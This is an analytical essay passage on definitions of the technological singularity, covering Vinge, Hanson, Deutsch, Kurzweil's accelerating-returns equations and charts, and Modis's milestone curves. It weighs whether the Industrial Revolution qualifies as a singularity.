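Hanson himself, in the 1998 discussion, objected to Vinge's goldfish comparison, which assumes that a creature can't understand anything far enough above it in intelligence. Hanson thought that a goldfish fails to understand us because it can't think abstractly about anything. Humans acquired general language and with it the ability to describe almost any subject, including minds unlike their own. On this view, there is only one great threshold and humans have already crossed it, so they could understand a superhuman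 mind at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly.

Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still supported the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but he said a more level-headed view had grown more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He described a creature whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's but which had extraordinarily good intuition, because it coordinated vast amounts of information below awareness. People could presumably talk to it. They might not learn how it reached its decisions, but its conscious part might not know either, just as a person often can't say where a good idea came from.

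Hal Finney, a software developer, raised a related doubt in the email list debate that followed the written comments (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He considered the popular claim that a posthuman will be to a human as a human is to an insect. He pointed out that insects may not understand anything. If so, their failure to understand people is no evidence of how far understanding can reach. For a fairer comparison, he considered something insects do have, a working model of their surroundings. By that measure, they deal with people rather well. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people who want to catch them, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have long thrived among humans.

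Finney concluded that people might likewise predict the parts of posthuman behaviour that mattered to them, without coming close to understanding posthuman thought. This counts against the claim that we could predict nothing, but it leaves open whether we would predict the things that turned out to matter most. A cockroach's model of people, for example, works until somebody lays down a new kind of poison, which the cockroach could not have predicted from its model.

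Michael Lorrey, another contributor to the list discussion, argued that the singularity is like a horizon, always ahead and never reached. In his view, people see further as they become more capable, so they always regard themselves as ordinary humans and something beyond them as superhuman. He added that internet civilization was already incomprehensible to at least some people alive at the time. Vinge recalls in *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* that a roboticist friend had made a similar point to him long before. The friend said that the future would not be unintelligible to someone riding the curve of increasing intelligence, and that he intended to ride it.

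Vinge granted that people who became greater than human might adapt to the change easily and would more properly regard it as a horizon. He still preferred "singularity", because the "innate flexibility of the human mind" could accommodate earlier technological horizons. This is his best answer to Lorrey's example. Someone from a remote village may find the internet baffling, but their child can grow up in a city and become a programmer, whereas no upbringing could make a programmer of a goldfish. Vinge also doubted that a person who had changed enough would still be the same person. He compared the change to an embryo growing into a child, who may contain everything that was in the embryo, though it seems odd to say that the embryo came to understand the world.

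In the same post Vinge guessed that the change would be as large as the difference "between a chimpanzee (or a goldfish :-) and a human". These comparisons differ in an important way, though Vinge treats them as nearly interchangeable. Chimpanzees learn to use some human tools and can connect symbols with objects, so they understand a little of what people do, while a goldfish understands none of it. If future minds are to us as we are to chimpanzees, we might understand fragments of their activity, which fits Vinge's milder claim much better than his stronger one.

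### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch went further than Hanson in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. Part of his argument comes from the theory of computation. A general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory. A brain can do at least this much, since a person can follow a program step by step with pencil and paper. Deutsch adds that people can also create and criticise explanations, and he thinks this ability, like general-purpose computation, has no higher form. He therefore rejects the idea of a superhuman mind. Machines could think faster and remember more, but people could use machines to make up the difference.

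Deutsch's argument depends heavily on the phrase "in principle." Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day reads about 2.2 billion words in fifty years. If the shortest full explanation of some future device ran to a trillion words, reading it at that rate would take more than 450 times as long. Deutsch can answer that good explanations compress, as Newton's laws compress an endless list of planetary positions, and that nobody needs to read every detail to understand how a thing works. But no one has shown that everything worth explaining can be compressed enough for a person to read in a lifetime.

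A clerk could execute a chess program by hand and make excellent moves without ever learning why they were good, so the universality of computation doesn't by itself show that people can understand everything. Deutsch also needs his separate claim about explanation, and the main evidence for that is the success of science so far. That record is impressive, but it consists of problems people have solved. If there were truths that humans couldn't even formulate, we couldn't count them as failures.

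The physicist David Wolpert takes this possibility seriously. In an essay for *Aeon*, which the Santa Fe Institute summarises, he suggests that people may be in a similar position to dogs, which probably can't comprehend that a can of dog food is made from processed rocks. He asks which features of the universe might be just as far beyond human language, mathematics and science. He doesn't prove that there are any. But our failure to notice them is weak evidence that there are none, because a dog doesn't notice what it can't understand either.

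If Deutsch is right, the world after superhuman machines would seem strange at first, but anyone could understand it with enough time and help, just as Mark Twain could come to understand the 21st century. Vinge would then lose his strongest reason for distinguishing the future Singularity from the printing press. The Industrial Revolution would still not be a singularity in his sense, because he requires a mind greater than a human's, which Deutsch considers impossible.

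## Kurzweil's definition: accelerating technology and a merger with machines

In his short definitions of the Singularity, Kurzweil mentions only the speed and depth of technological change. His longer explanations also require machines that surpass human intelligence, people who merge with them, and a cycle of self-improvement that people without enhancements can't follow. The Industrial Revolution arguably meets the short definitions but doesn't come close to meeting the longer ones.

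### Three wordings

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil describes technological change "so rapid and so profound" that it amounts to a rupture in human history. In *The Six Epochs*, he defines the Singularity as "a future period" when technology changes so quickly and deeply that human life "will be irreversibly transformed". The wording changes more in his next book on the subject, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), where he writes that people will merge with AI and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them, and he calls this event the Singularity.

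Both the 2001 and 2005 wordings require change that is fast and deep, and the 2005 wording also requires it to be permanent. The Industrial Revolution was deep and permanent. By 1851, more people in England and Wales lived in towns than in the countryside, and no government could have sent them back. Whether it was fast depends on the comparison, since neither wording specifies a rate. It took eighty years, which is fast compared with the thousand years before it but slow compared with the spread of the World Wide Web. The word "future" in the 2005 wording excludes the Industrial Revolution only because Kurzweil was writing after it, and someone in 1700 could have used the same sentence to predict it.

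The 2024 wording rules it out more firmly, because nobody's mind merged with a steam engine.

### What the longer account requires

In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) predicts that nonbiological intelligence will match human intelligence and then pass it. Tiny robots will work inside people's bodies and brains, and humans will merge with their technology. Kurzweil calls this "just the precursor" to the Singularity. Machines will be able to read and change their own designs, so they will improve themselves in ever shorter cycles. The Singularity comes when progress is so fast that people without enhancements can't follow it.

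Kurzweil expects machines to surpass human intelligence soon after matching it because they can copy what they learn. He and his colleagues spent years teaching one computer to recognise continuous speech, and other computers could then load the result in seconds. A person who has learned French can't copy that knowledge to someone else. Kurzweil also expects a merger with machines to change people greatly, because the brain has room for only about a hundred trillion connections while machine capacity keeps doubling. Once some of a person's thinking happened in a machine, that part would grow until nearly all of the person's thinking was nonbiological.

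If machines redesigned themselves until no human could follow the changes, but nobody ever connected a brain to one, that would be a singularity by the definition in Kurzweil's 2005 interview but not by the one in his 2024 book. Kurzweil probably sees no need to choose between the definitions, because he expects the merger to happen anyway. Vinge would count this case as a singularity, since a merger is only one of his routes to greater-than-human intelligence.

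Because he expects this merger, Kurzweil can also describe the world after the Singularity as a continuation of human civilization. In *The Six Epochs*, he writes that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". This is a very broad use of "human", since such a machine might share little with people except a design descended from theirs.

### The dates and the size of the gain

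Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that an AI will pass a valid Turing test by 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to identify the machine. Turing didn't specify how to run it, so Kurzweil agreed on stricter rules with Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur who bet against him. Kurzweil points out that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass, because instant answers to hard mathematical problems would give it away. He therefore expects the first machine that passes to be far better than the best humans in most fields.

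Kurzweil also states the 2029 forecast more broadly. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as predicting an AI that can do everything any human being can do, which is more than a text conversation can test. In 2010, he rated his past predictions as 86 percent accurate, but *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates were much lower. Because his record is disputed, his dates need support from his argument.

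Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045. In the 2005 interview, he writes that the nonbiological intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He bases this figure on the price of computing hardware in a later chapter of the 2005 book. He expects a thousand dollars to buy 10^26 calculations per second in the mid-2040s, which is his estimate for all human brains together. A trillion dollars spent on computing in a year would then buy a billion times that computing power.

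Other versions of the forecast describe a different gain. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* quotes him as saying that humans will multiply their own effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. Daniel S. Smith, a *Times of Israel* blogger, quotes a passage from the 2005 book that puts the expansion at "a factor of trillions". In the 2024 book, Kurzweil writes of extending human minds many millions-fold by 2045. He expects the nonbiological part of a mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part when people start connecting their brains to the cloud in the 2030s, and he reports that computing power per dollar doubles about every sixteen months. At that rate, ten doublings would take a little over thirteen years and turn thousands into millions by the mid-2040s, and reaching a billion would take another thirteen years.

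All these figures measure computation. Kurzweil writes that human-level ability requires the right software as well as enough hardware. A billion times as many calculations need not mean a billion times as much intelligence, and nobody has a unit for measuring intelligence.

The choice of 2045 is also hard to explain. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts asks why the developments he predicts for the early 2030s wouldn't already be a profound transformation. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, an anniversary collection of his essays, even expects machine intelligence to overtake that of the whole human race at around 2030. In the 2005 book, he answers that these developments won't yet be a profound expansion of our intelligence, but he doesn't explain why matching the whole species isn't enough when exceeding it a billionfold is. AI Impacts suggests that the billionfold figure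 might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened.

### S-curves and the five paradigms of computing

Kurzweil derives the dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. People use each generation of tools to make the next, so better tools shorten the wait for still better ones. Kurzweil writes that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas later engineers design them on computers that work out many of the details automatically.

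A single technology improves slowly at first, then rapidly, and then levels off as it nears its limits, so a graph of its progress is shaped like a stretched S. As progress slows, investors put money into alternatives, and the successor is usually already in use in some small market. In the 1950s, for example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum. By then, manufacturers were already using transistors in portable radios. Transistors began a new S-curve as the old one flattened, and Kurzweil sees the long exponential trend as a series of such curves.

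Kurzweil's main evidence is the history of computing, in which five paradigms followed one another, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. He plots 49 machines from across the 20th century and finds that the growth rate itself rose. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Computers took ninety years to reach the first million instructions per second for a thousand dollars, and by 2001 they were gaining that much every day.

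But a succession of S-curves doesn't guarantee exponential growth. Suppose each technology improves a thousandfold over twenty years and then stalls. Five in a row give a factor of 10^15 in a century, and on a graph of the whole century the steps look like a smooth exponential. If each takes twice as long as the one before, though, the same five need 620 years and growth slows throughout. For the trend to hold, every successor must arrive on time with as much room to improve as the last one had. This had happened four times in computing when Kurzweil wrote, but it hasn't happened in other technologies. Jets replaced propellers on long routes around 1960, and today's airliners cruise at about the same speed as those early jets. Concorde flew twice as fast and retired in 2003 without a successor.

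Kurzweil can reply that the law applies most clearly to information technology. In 2001 he claimed it for all technology but said information technologies show it most precisely. His 2024 book states it only for information technologies. He extends it to the rest of life by forecasting that everything important will become an information technology. For instance, he expected that by the 2020s people would make almost any product from cheap materials with table-top machines that rearrange molecules. The broader forecast isn't evidence that the law is general.

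Kurzweil also expected the changeovers to continue. He predicted that Moore's Law would end no later than 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would take over. In 2024, he still described transistors' physical limits as lying ahead. Computing power per dollar had nevertheless kept growing exponentially, so his forecast of the trend was more accurate than his forecast of the technology behind it.

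Sceptics ask how anyone can forecast technology as a whole when nobody can predict which company or design will win. Kurzweil compares it to a gas, whose overall pressure is predictable even though the path of a single molecule is not. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the forecast seem more reliable than it is, because chip makers, unlike molecules, respond to predictions. Kurzweil mentions a suggestion by Randy Isaac of IBM that Moore's Law is merely a set of industry expectations and goals. If Isaac was right, the trend is smooth partly because companies pay to keep it smooth, and it could end when they can no longer do so.

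### The equations

In a sidebar to the 2001 essay, Kurzweil turns the feedback into a small mathematical model. V is the power of computers per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build them, and t is time. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, so V = C1 × W. He also assumes that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. Together these give

dW/dt = k × W, where k = C1 × C2.

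In this model, knowledge W grows at a rate of k times its current level, so people learn faster as they know more. The solution is W = W0 × e^(kt), which is ordinary exponential growth with a doubling time of ln 2 divided by k. Kurzweil leaves out W0, the knowledge that exists at the start, which must be above zero for knowledge to grow.

The historical doubling time was shrinking, so he adds N, the amount people spend on computing, and lets it grow exponentially too. Knowledge now grows at the rate k × N × W. If N = e^(rt), the solution is

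W = W0 × e^((k/r) × (e^(rt) − 1)).

The exponent itself grows exponentially, which is what he means by double exponential growth.

Kurzweil instead prints the formula V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t) and calls it a double exponential. Raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so this equals Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²). Its growth rate rises linearly (1, 2, 3, 4), while that of a double exponential rises exponentially (1, 2, 4, 8). The error matters little because his assumptions do lead to the result he claims.

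His formula for the historical data is a true double exponential. For a year y, it gives the calculations per second that a thousand dollars buys as

10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11).

The doubling time falls from about 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000. Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that one human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. If the formula is extended, a thousand dollars buys that much computing power towards the end of 2023, and ten billion times as much in 2049.

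This formula implies that computing power per dollar should have grown about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, with a doubling time of eleven months by the end. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil reports growth of about 11,200-fold since the 2005 book appeared, or one doubling every sixteen months. He may have measured the two series differently, but that is unlikely to explain a twentyfold gap. Growth remained exponential, but the growth rate stopped rising, so the evidence since 2005 supports the first version of his model and counts against the second.

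### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil makes a similar claim about technology in general. In *The Six Epochs*, he says the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade, and concludes from this that the 21st century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

Suppose the world makes one year of progress per year in 2000 and this rate doubles every decade. After t years the rate is 2^(t/10), which reaches 1,024 in 2100. Integrating it over the century gives (10/ln 2) × (2^10 − 1), or about 14,800 years of progress. The total is closer to Kurzweil's figure if each whole decade is counted at the rate reached at its end, so that the first ten years count double and the next ten count fourfold.

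| Method | 20th century | 21st century | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous sum | 14.4 years | 14,759 years | 1,024 |
| Each decade at its closing rate | 20.0 years | 20,460 years | 1,024 |
| Kurzweil's figures in 2005 | about 20 years | about 20,000 years | about 1,000 |

Using each decade's closing rate also reproduces his claim that the next century's worth of progress will take 25 years, since 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100. A continuous sum gives about 30 years. Both methods give the same ratio between the centuries because each decade comes ten doublings after its counterpart in the previous century.

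The total depends heavily on the doubling time. If the rate doubled every twenty years, the 21st century would bring about 900 years of progress, less than a twentieth of Kurzweil's figure. Unlike computing power per dollar, a "year of progress" can't be measured directly. Anyone estimating the rate of paradigm shifts has to decide which changes count, and the same problem affects Kurzweil's chart of historical milestones.

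Even if the rate of progress doubles every decade, as Kurzweil claims, that isn't enough to produce a singularity in 2045. Progress that year would be 2^4.5, or about 23, times as fast as in 2000, so a change that used to take ten years would take about five months. That would be bewildering, but Kurzweil imagines far faster progress, with scientists a million times more intelligent than today's working a million times faster and making a century of progress in an hour. At one doubling per decade, a millionfold increase takes two hundred years. He adds that the acceleration is itself accelerating, but he doesn't say by how much. To reach a millionfold increase by 2045, he needs machines to take over the research.

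### Who would see the rupture?

Kurzweil's curve is exponential, so it stays finite at every date. It also has no natural bend, although he often refers to the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes noticeable. In 2005, he wrote that the world was beginning to reach the knee, and in 2024, he placed the start of the sharply steepening part in the early 2020s. The position of the knee depends on the scale of the graph. If a quantity doubles repeatedly from one to a thousand, its curve seems to take off near the end. If the same graph is extended to a million, that stretch looks flat.

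For Kurzweil, the fixed capacity of the human brain marks the Singularity, since the shape of the curve cannot. In his parable in *The Six Epochs*, lily pads on a lake double every few days. The owner goes on holiday when they cover less than one percent of the lake, and seven doublings later they cover all of it and his fish are dead. The pads kept doubling at the same rate, but the last doublings mattered because the lake had a fixed size. Similarly, the doublings of machine intelligence matter most when they carry it past what an unaided person can follow.

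Kurzweil is less clear about who would experience a rupture. In 2005, he attributed that view to "unenhanced biological humanity". But in the anniversary collection, he writes that people who choose to remain biological won't really notice the Singularity, except that machines will seem to be their "transcendent servants". According to the 2024 book, people who merge with machines will enhance their thinking quickly enough to adapt. If one group keeps up and the other hardly notices, nobody who lives through the Singularity sees a rupture. The most sensible reading is that he means how it looks in advance, to someone with today's brain who tries to imagine 2045.

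Kurzweil still thinks people can see past the horizon. In the 2005 interview, he argues that people can reason about life after the Singularity just as physicists can draw conclusions about the inside of a black hole without having been there. He also expects the later intelligence to grow out of human civilization, so it shouldn't be wholly alien. The black hole analogy is weaker than it looks because physicists have a well-tested theory of gravity to extend into the black hole, while nobody has a tested theory of how superhuman minds behave.

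Kurzweil has since become more cautious. In 2024, he wrote that nobody can say with confidence what life will be like after the Singularity, and that he uses the metaphor because it captures our inability to comprehend such a change. In an NZ Herald interview, he said that people can't anticipate something thousands or millions of times more powerful than the brain. This brings him close to Vinge, with whom he had disagreed on this point.

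### If new ideas are getting harder to find

In Kurzweil's equations, a given research effort always raises knowledge by the same percentage. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* and found that the percentage has been falling. They estimated that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves about every thirteen years. In their best-known example, Moore's Law, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than eighteen times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Over roughly twenty doublings, that works out to about 15 percent more effort for each doubling than for the one before.

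Later work disputes how general the decline is. *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Teresa Fort and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers at American firms had become more productive at generating patents, and attributed slower growth to other causes. But patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, and the finding doesn't resolve the problem for chips, which matter most to Kurzweil's case.

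Kurzweil's partial reply is that people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. *The Six Epochs* gives the example of computing, which grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to an industry with revenue of more than a trillion dollars. More effort can make up for lower productivity, and in chips it did. But Kurzweil uses growing resources to explain why progress speeds up. If N in his equation is taken to be the number of researchers, an eighteenfold increase should have made knowledge grow eighteen times as fast, and the number of transistors should have been doubling every forty days. It kept doubling about every two years, so the extra researchers only kept the pace steady. The number of researchers also can't keep rising like that indefinitely, since two more eighteenfold increases would require 324 times as many.

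His better reply is that machines will become the researchers. In the 2005 book, he answers the objection that progress must slow once it is too fast for humans to follow by arguing that the shift to nonbiological intelligence will let the acceleration continue. The same reply also applies to the argument from Bloom and colleagues. If machines do all the research, each doubling of computing power also doubles the number of researchers. The next doubling needs 15 percent more effort but has twice the workforce, so it takes about 58 percent as long. If the first doubling takes two years, infinitely many doublings would take less than five years in total. Physical limits would stop the series long before it finished, but a fall in research productivity of this size wouldn't prevent runaway growth.

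With this reply, Kurzweil's case depends on machines improving their own designs, as Good's and Vinge's did. A century of improvement in computing can't show that progress will keep accelerating, because for much of that time a growing human workforce made up for the problems getting harder. The calculation also assumes that research needs only more computing. It leaves out delays such as the time it takes to build a chip factory, which would slow this runaway as they would Vinge's.

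## The Industrial Revolution on Kurzweil's scale of paradigm shifts

Kurzweil includes the Industrial Revolution on his "Countdown to Singularity" chart in *The Six Epochs*. It is one of about twenty points, from the origin of life to the personal computer. Printing and the experimental method come just before it, and the telephone, electricity and radio come just after.

### How to read the chart

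Each point's horizontal position shows how many years ago an event happened, and its height shows how many years passed before the next event. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. Kurzweil also prints a version with a linear time scale, in which everything since the first apes is squeezed against one edge.

On the logarithmic version, the points fall close to a straight line. Life began about four billion years ago, and two billion years passed before complex cells appeared. The personal computer arrived nearly thirty years before Kurzweil's book, and the World Wide Web followed fourteen years later. In both cases, the second event came about halfway between the first and the present. The Industrial Revolution fits the pattern too. Bell's telephone patent of 1876 came 107 years after Watt's patent of 1769, which is 45 percent of the 236 years between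 Watt's patent and the book.

For Kurzweil, the Industrial Revolution is a step on the way to the Singularity. Nothing on the chart sets it apart from printing or the telephone. If it counted as a singularity because it came so soon after the previous great change, agriculture and the first city-states would count too, since they also followed more quickly than the changes before them.

But the chart can't show that the Industrial Revolution was an ordinary step, because both axes measure only time. The Industrial Revolution's point would be in the same place even if it had mattered ten times as much as printing.

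### The six epochs

Kurzweil also calls the Singularity "the next high-level paradigm shift". He divides the history of the universe into six epochs according to where information is stored, and he ranks shifts between epochs, such as the Singularity, above shifts within them.

| Epoch | Where the information is | What leads to the next epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atomic structures | DNA evolves |
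| 2. Biology | DNA | Brains evolve |
| 3. Brains | Neural patterns | Technology evolves |
| 4. Technology | Hardware and software designs | Technology masters the methods of biology, including human intelligence |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Human technology that includes the methods of biology | Greatly expanded intelligence spreads through the universe |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe | |

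Kurzweil uses "indirection" to describe how a capability created in each epoch brings about the next. DNA guided the evolution of brains, and people with brains and opposable thumbs made tools. The fourth epoch runs from the first simple tools to computers, so it includes hand axes, steam engines and laptops. The Industrial Revolution was a paradigm shift within this epoch, whereas the Singularity begins the fifth.

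This rule is reasonable for the first four epochs. DNA, brains and technology each provided a new place to store and process information. The steam engine didn't, because its design existed in engineers' heads and drawings, as the design of a water mill had before it. Jacquard's punched cards stored patterns in a form that a machine could use, but Kurzweil counts automatic machines as part of the fourth epoch.

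The rule works less well for the last two epochs. The fifth merges two stores of information that already exist, brains and hardware, and the sixth spreads the result through space. Writing gave people a new store outside their bodies, but Kurzweil makes it a point on the chart and not the start of an epoch. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry also divided history by changes in how information is passed on, but their list in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995) uses different divisions and ends with human language.

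Indirection doesn't identify the boundaries between epochs either, because it also happens within an epoch. Engineers of the Industrial Revolution, for example, used machine tools to make better machine tools. The line on the chart also runs straight from cells through brains to computers. If the arrival of brains and then of technology didn't bend it, the chart gives no reason to expect a break when the two merge.

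So Kurzweil has a principled reason for ranking the Industrial Revolution below the arrival of brains, but a much weaker one for ranking it below the Singularity. Someone who knew his rule but not his forecast would probably not have chosen the merger of technology and human intelligence as the fifth epoch.

### A straight line from any list

A more basic problem with the chart is that the choice of events can produce a straight line. Suppose a historian lists four events that happened 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, each half as old as the one before. The gaps between them are 500, 250 and 125 years. On Kurzweil's axes, the first three events are at (1,000, 500), (500, 250) and (250, 125), and these points lie on a straight line. The line appears whatever the events were, as long as the historian picks fewer from the distant past than from the recent past, in roughly this proportion.

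A scholar in 1500 could have drawn a similar line. He might have chosen the fall of the western Roman Empire in 476, the call for the First Crusade in 1095, the Black Death's arrival in Europe in 1347 and Gutenberg's press in about 1450. In 1500, the first three were 1,024, 405 and 153 years old, and the gaps before the next event were 619, 252 and about 103 years. Each gap is between 60 and 68 percent of the event's age, so the points lie close to a straight line that leads down to 1500. Such events are easy to find, and these four are fairly conventional choices.

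A line like this always ends in the year from which the events' ages are counted. If each event is half as old as the one before, infinitely many events fit before that year, and the gaps between them shrink to zero as it approaches. Taken literally, Kurzweil's line therefore ends at about the time he drew it. He gets the date of 2045 from the price of computing, not from this chart.

The chart's enormous range also makes a straight line likely. The gap after an event can't be longer than the event's age, because the next event has already happened, so no point can lie above the diagonal where the two are equal. A point far below the diagonal would require, say, a billion-year-old event followed by another only a few thousand years later. A list of twenty or thirty events from the whole of history is unlikely to include such a pair, and geologists usually couldn't date the two precisely enough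 to tell them apart.

The physicist Theodore Modis, who collected much of the data that Kurzweil uses, raised this kind of objection to his own work. In an afterthought to *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) recalls someone telling him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He wonders whether people a thousand years from now will know what either of them was. He writes that we are more aware of recent events, that fewer old ones stay in society's memory, and that this alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones".

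Even if the objection is right, technology clearly changes faster now than it once did. Toolmakers produced much the same kind of hand axe for more than a million years, and archaeologists know this from the axes themselves, not from a list of great events. But we can't use the chart to work out how much change has sped up, or whether the acceleration will end in a singularity.

### Fifteen lists from one period

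Kurzweil replies that the straight line doesn't depend on his choice of events. He plots fifteen lists together, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The compilers chose different events and sometimes dated the same event differently, which thickens the line but doesn't change the overall trend.

The reply addresses the suspicion that Kurzweil picked events to suit his theory, but not the bias towards recent events, because people living at about the same time drew up all fifteen lists. The published ones come from the late 20th century and the first few years of the 21st. If everyone remembers recent events better, adding more lists from the same period won't remove the error. Lists from 1500 and 1800 would be a better test, since they would show whether the line leads to our own time or to whenever the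 list was compiled.

Kurzweil calls the fifteen lists "different", but they are not all independent. In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book, Modis (2006) complains that one list is simply the average of thirteen others. Another is Modis's own, which he says the earlier lists influenced. A third came from the biochemist Paul Boyer without dates, which Modis supplied. Excluding these three leaves twelve lists.

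These twelve lists provide very little evidence about the Industrial Revolution. Several end with the appearance of modern humans, and the museum's ends with Columbus. Modis (2002) prints the first thirteen lists in full in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, and the Industrial Revolution appears by name only in his own. Boyer's list has a similar entry, which Modis dated to 200 years ago, about human control over nature and the population explosion that followed. Sagan's list has nothing between the Renaissance and the present.

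Sagan's list also shows how much the method of compiling can affect the result. He fitted the history of the universe into a single calendar year, in which one second stands for about 475 years. For the last five thousand years he listed roughly one event per second, so the events in that part of the list are all four or five hundred years apart and show no acceleration.

Richard Coren, who compiled another of the fifteen lists, counted his last two dates back from 2140, which makes printing 695 years old and digital electronics 195. Counted from 2000, they would be 555 and 55. Moving the starting year by 140 years makes no visible difference to the age of the first mammals but more than triples the age of digital electronics. The choice of starting year therefore matters most at the recent end of the line, which is the part anyone would use to date a singularity.

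### Modis's 28 milestones

Modis tried to turn the thirteen lists in the 2002 paper, which contain 302 dates, into a measurement. He sorted the dates into periods that get longer the further back they go, choosing the lengths so that each period contained one cluster. He used the peaks of the clusters as 28 "canonical" milestones, from the big bang to the Internet. The Industrial Revolution is number 25, at 223 years before 2000.

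Kurzweil reproduces these milestones and says that combining the lists removes the noise. However, the method helps to produce the straight line. If each period is shorter than the last by a similar factor, picking one milestone from each tends to give ages that shrink in the same way. Several of Modis's ages roughly halve, for example from 4 billion years to 2.1 billion and then 1 billion, and from 223 years to 100 and then 50.

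Modis wanted to know how much complexity each milestone had added to the world, but nobody has a unit for complexity. He therefore defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all the milestones are equally important, which gives

added complexity = importance / years until the next milestone.

By Modis's dates, 123 years passed between the Industrial Revolution and the next milestone, modern physics with electricity and the car, and another 50 years passed before the milestone after that. Because he assumes that all milestones are equally important, the shorter interval implies that modern physics added about two and a half times as much complexity. He derived this ratio from the dates and didn't measure the effects of either change. His assumption also rules out in advance that the Industrial Revolution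 was more important than the milestones before and after it.

Modis gave the Industrial Revolution a much more prominent place when he looked at the same data more closely. He saw seven stages in which the pace of change rose and then levelled off. The last, which he calls "scientific", runs from the Renaissance to modern physics, with the steam engine at its centre. The central events of the other six are the formation of stars, multicellular life, walking upright with the first stone tools, the use of fire, rock art, and writing with the wheel. Modis doesn't treat agriculture, nuclear energy or the Internet as central to any stage, because he thinks they came when the pace was high but steady.

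Modis's scheme, a rival to Kurzweil's epochs, counts the steam engine among its seven major turning points. Modis admits that he drew the seven curves by eye because there were too few data points to fit them properly. The curves are no better founded than the epochs, but they show that one can divide the same history into levels and put the Industrial Revolution at the top.

### Acceleration or a peak?

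Modis used his milestones to forecast the next ones on two curves, one exponential and one logistic. On the exponential curve, each milestone adds about twice as much complexity as the last, so the gaps shrink from 13.4 years to 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on. The remaining gaps total less than 26 years, after which there could be no more change. On the logistic curve, growth eventually levels off. The pace of change was highest around 1990 on this curve, and he expected the next three milestones in about 2038, 2083 and 2152.

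Modis preferred the logistic curve partly because he found the exponential's forecast absurd and partly because the logistic fitted better, with a confidence level of 70 percent against 30 percent for the exponential. Each figure is the chance of seeing errors at least as large as the actual ones if that curve is right, not the chance that the curve is right, and 30 percent is far too high to reject the exponential. In the 2006 review, Modis wrote that there were too many uncertainties to take the fits seriously.

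In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, with twenty more years of data, Modis points out that the exponential curve predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, none of which occurred. It also implied a new milestone every six days by 2022. Modis's exponential grows with each milestone rather than each year, so it reaches infinity on a fixed date. Its failure is evidence against extending the line on Kurzweil's chart, but not against his forecasts for computing, which stay finite on every date. The test also depends on what counts as a milestone. For example, someone compiling a list could have counted the iPhone, which Apple began selling in 2007, as the milestone predicted for 2008.

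The logistic forecast hasn't done well either. By 2012, Modis had moved the next milestone to 2033. Modis (2025) accepts AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, and *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than forecast. He now fits a logistic curve to fourteen milestones in human history since the domestication of fire, and expects the next one around 2050. The peak has moved from about 1990 to the early 21st century.

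Modis finds that change is fastest in his own lifetime, and Kurzweil finds that the line leads to his. Anyone who compiles a list of events and remembers recent ones best would get this kind of result in any era. In both 2002 and 2026, Modis remarked on how neatly the peak coincides with the lives of the baby boomers.

Modis also offers an argument from physics. Coffee with a layer of cream on top is easy to describe, and so is coffee with the cream completely mixed in, but the swirls in between are complex. He suggests that society may now be at the swirling stage, after which complexity would fall. He acknowledges that this is only an analogy, and it is not a close one, because nothing renews the swirls in the cup, whereas sunlight continually supplies the earth with energy that can sustain complex structures.

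His main argument against Kurzweil's singularity is the more general one that no growth process in nature stays exponential forever. Kurzweil agrees and, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), maintains that the two differ only about how long the levelling off will take.

Modis may well be right that growth must end, but he has often expected limits too soon, so his curves are a poor guide to when it will end. In 2012, he thought that the number of transistors on a microprocessor would grow less than eightfold before levelling off. Intel's newest chip on his graph had about three billion, and Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion, some thirty times as many. He also expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to stall for a time at 33 percent of the population, but by 2022 about two-thirds of the world was online.

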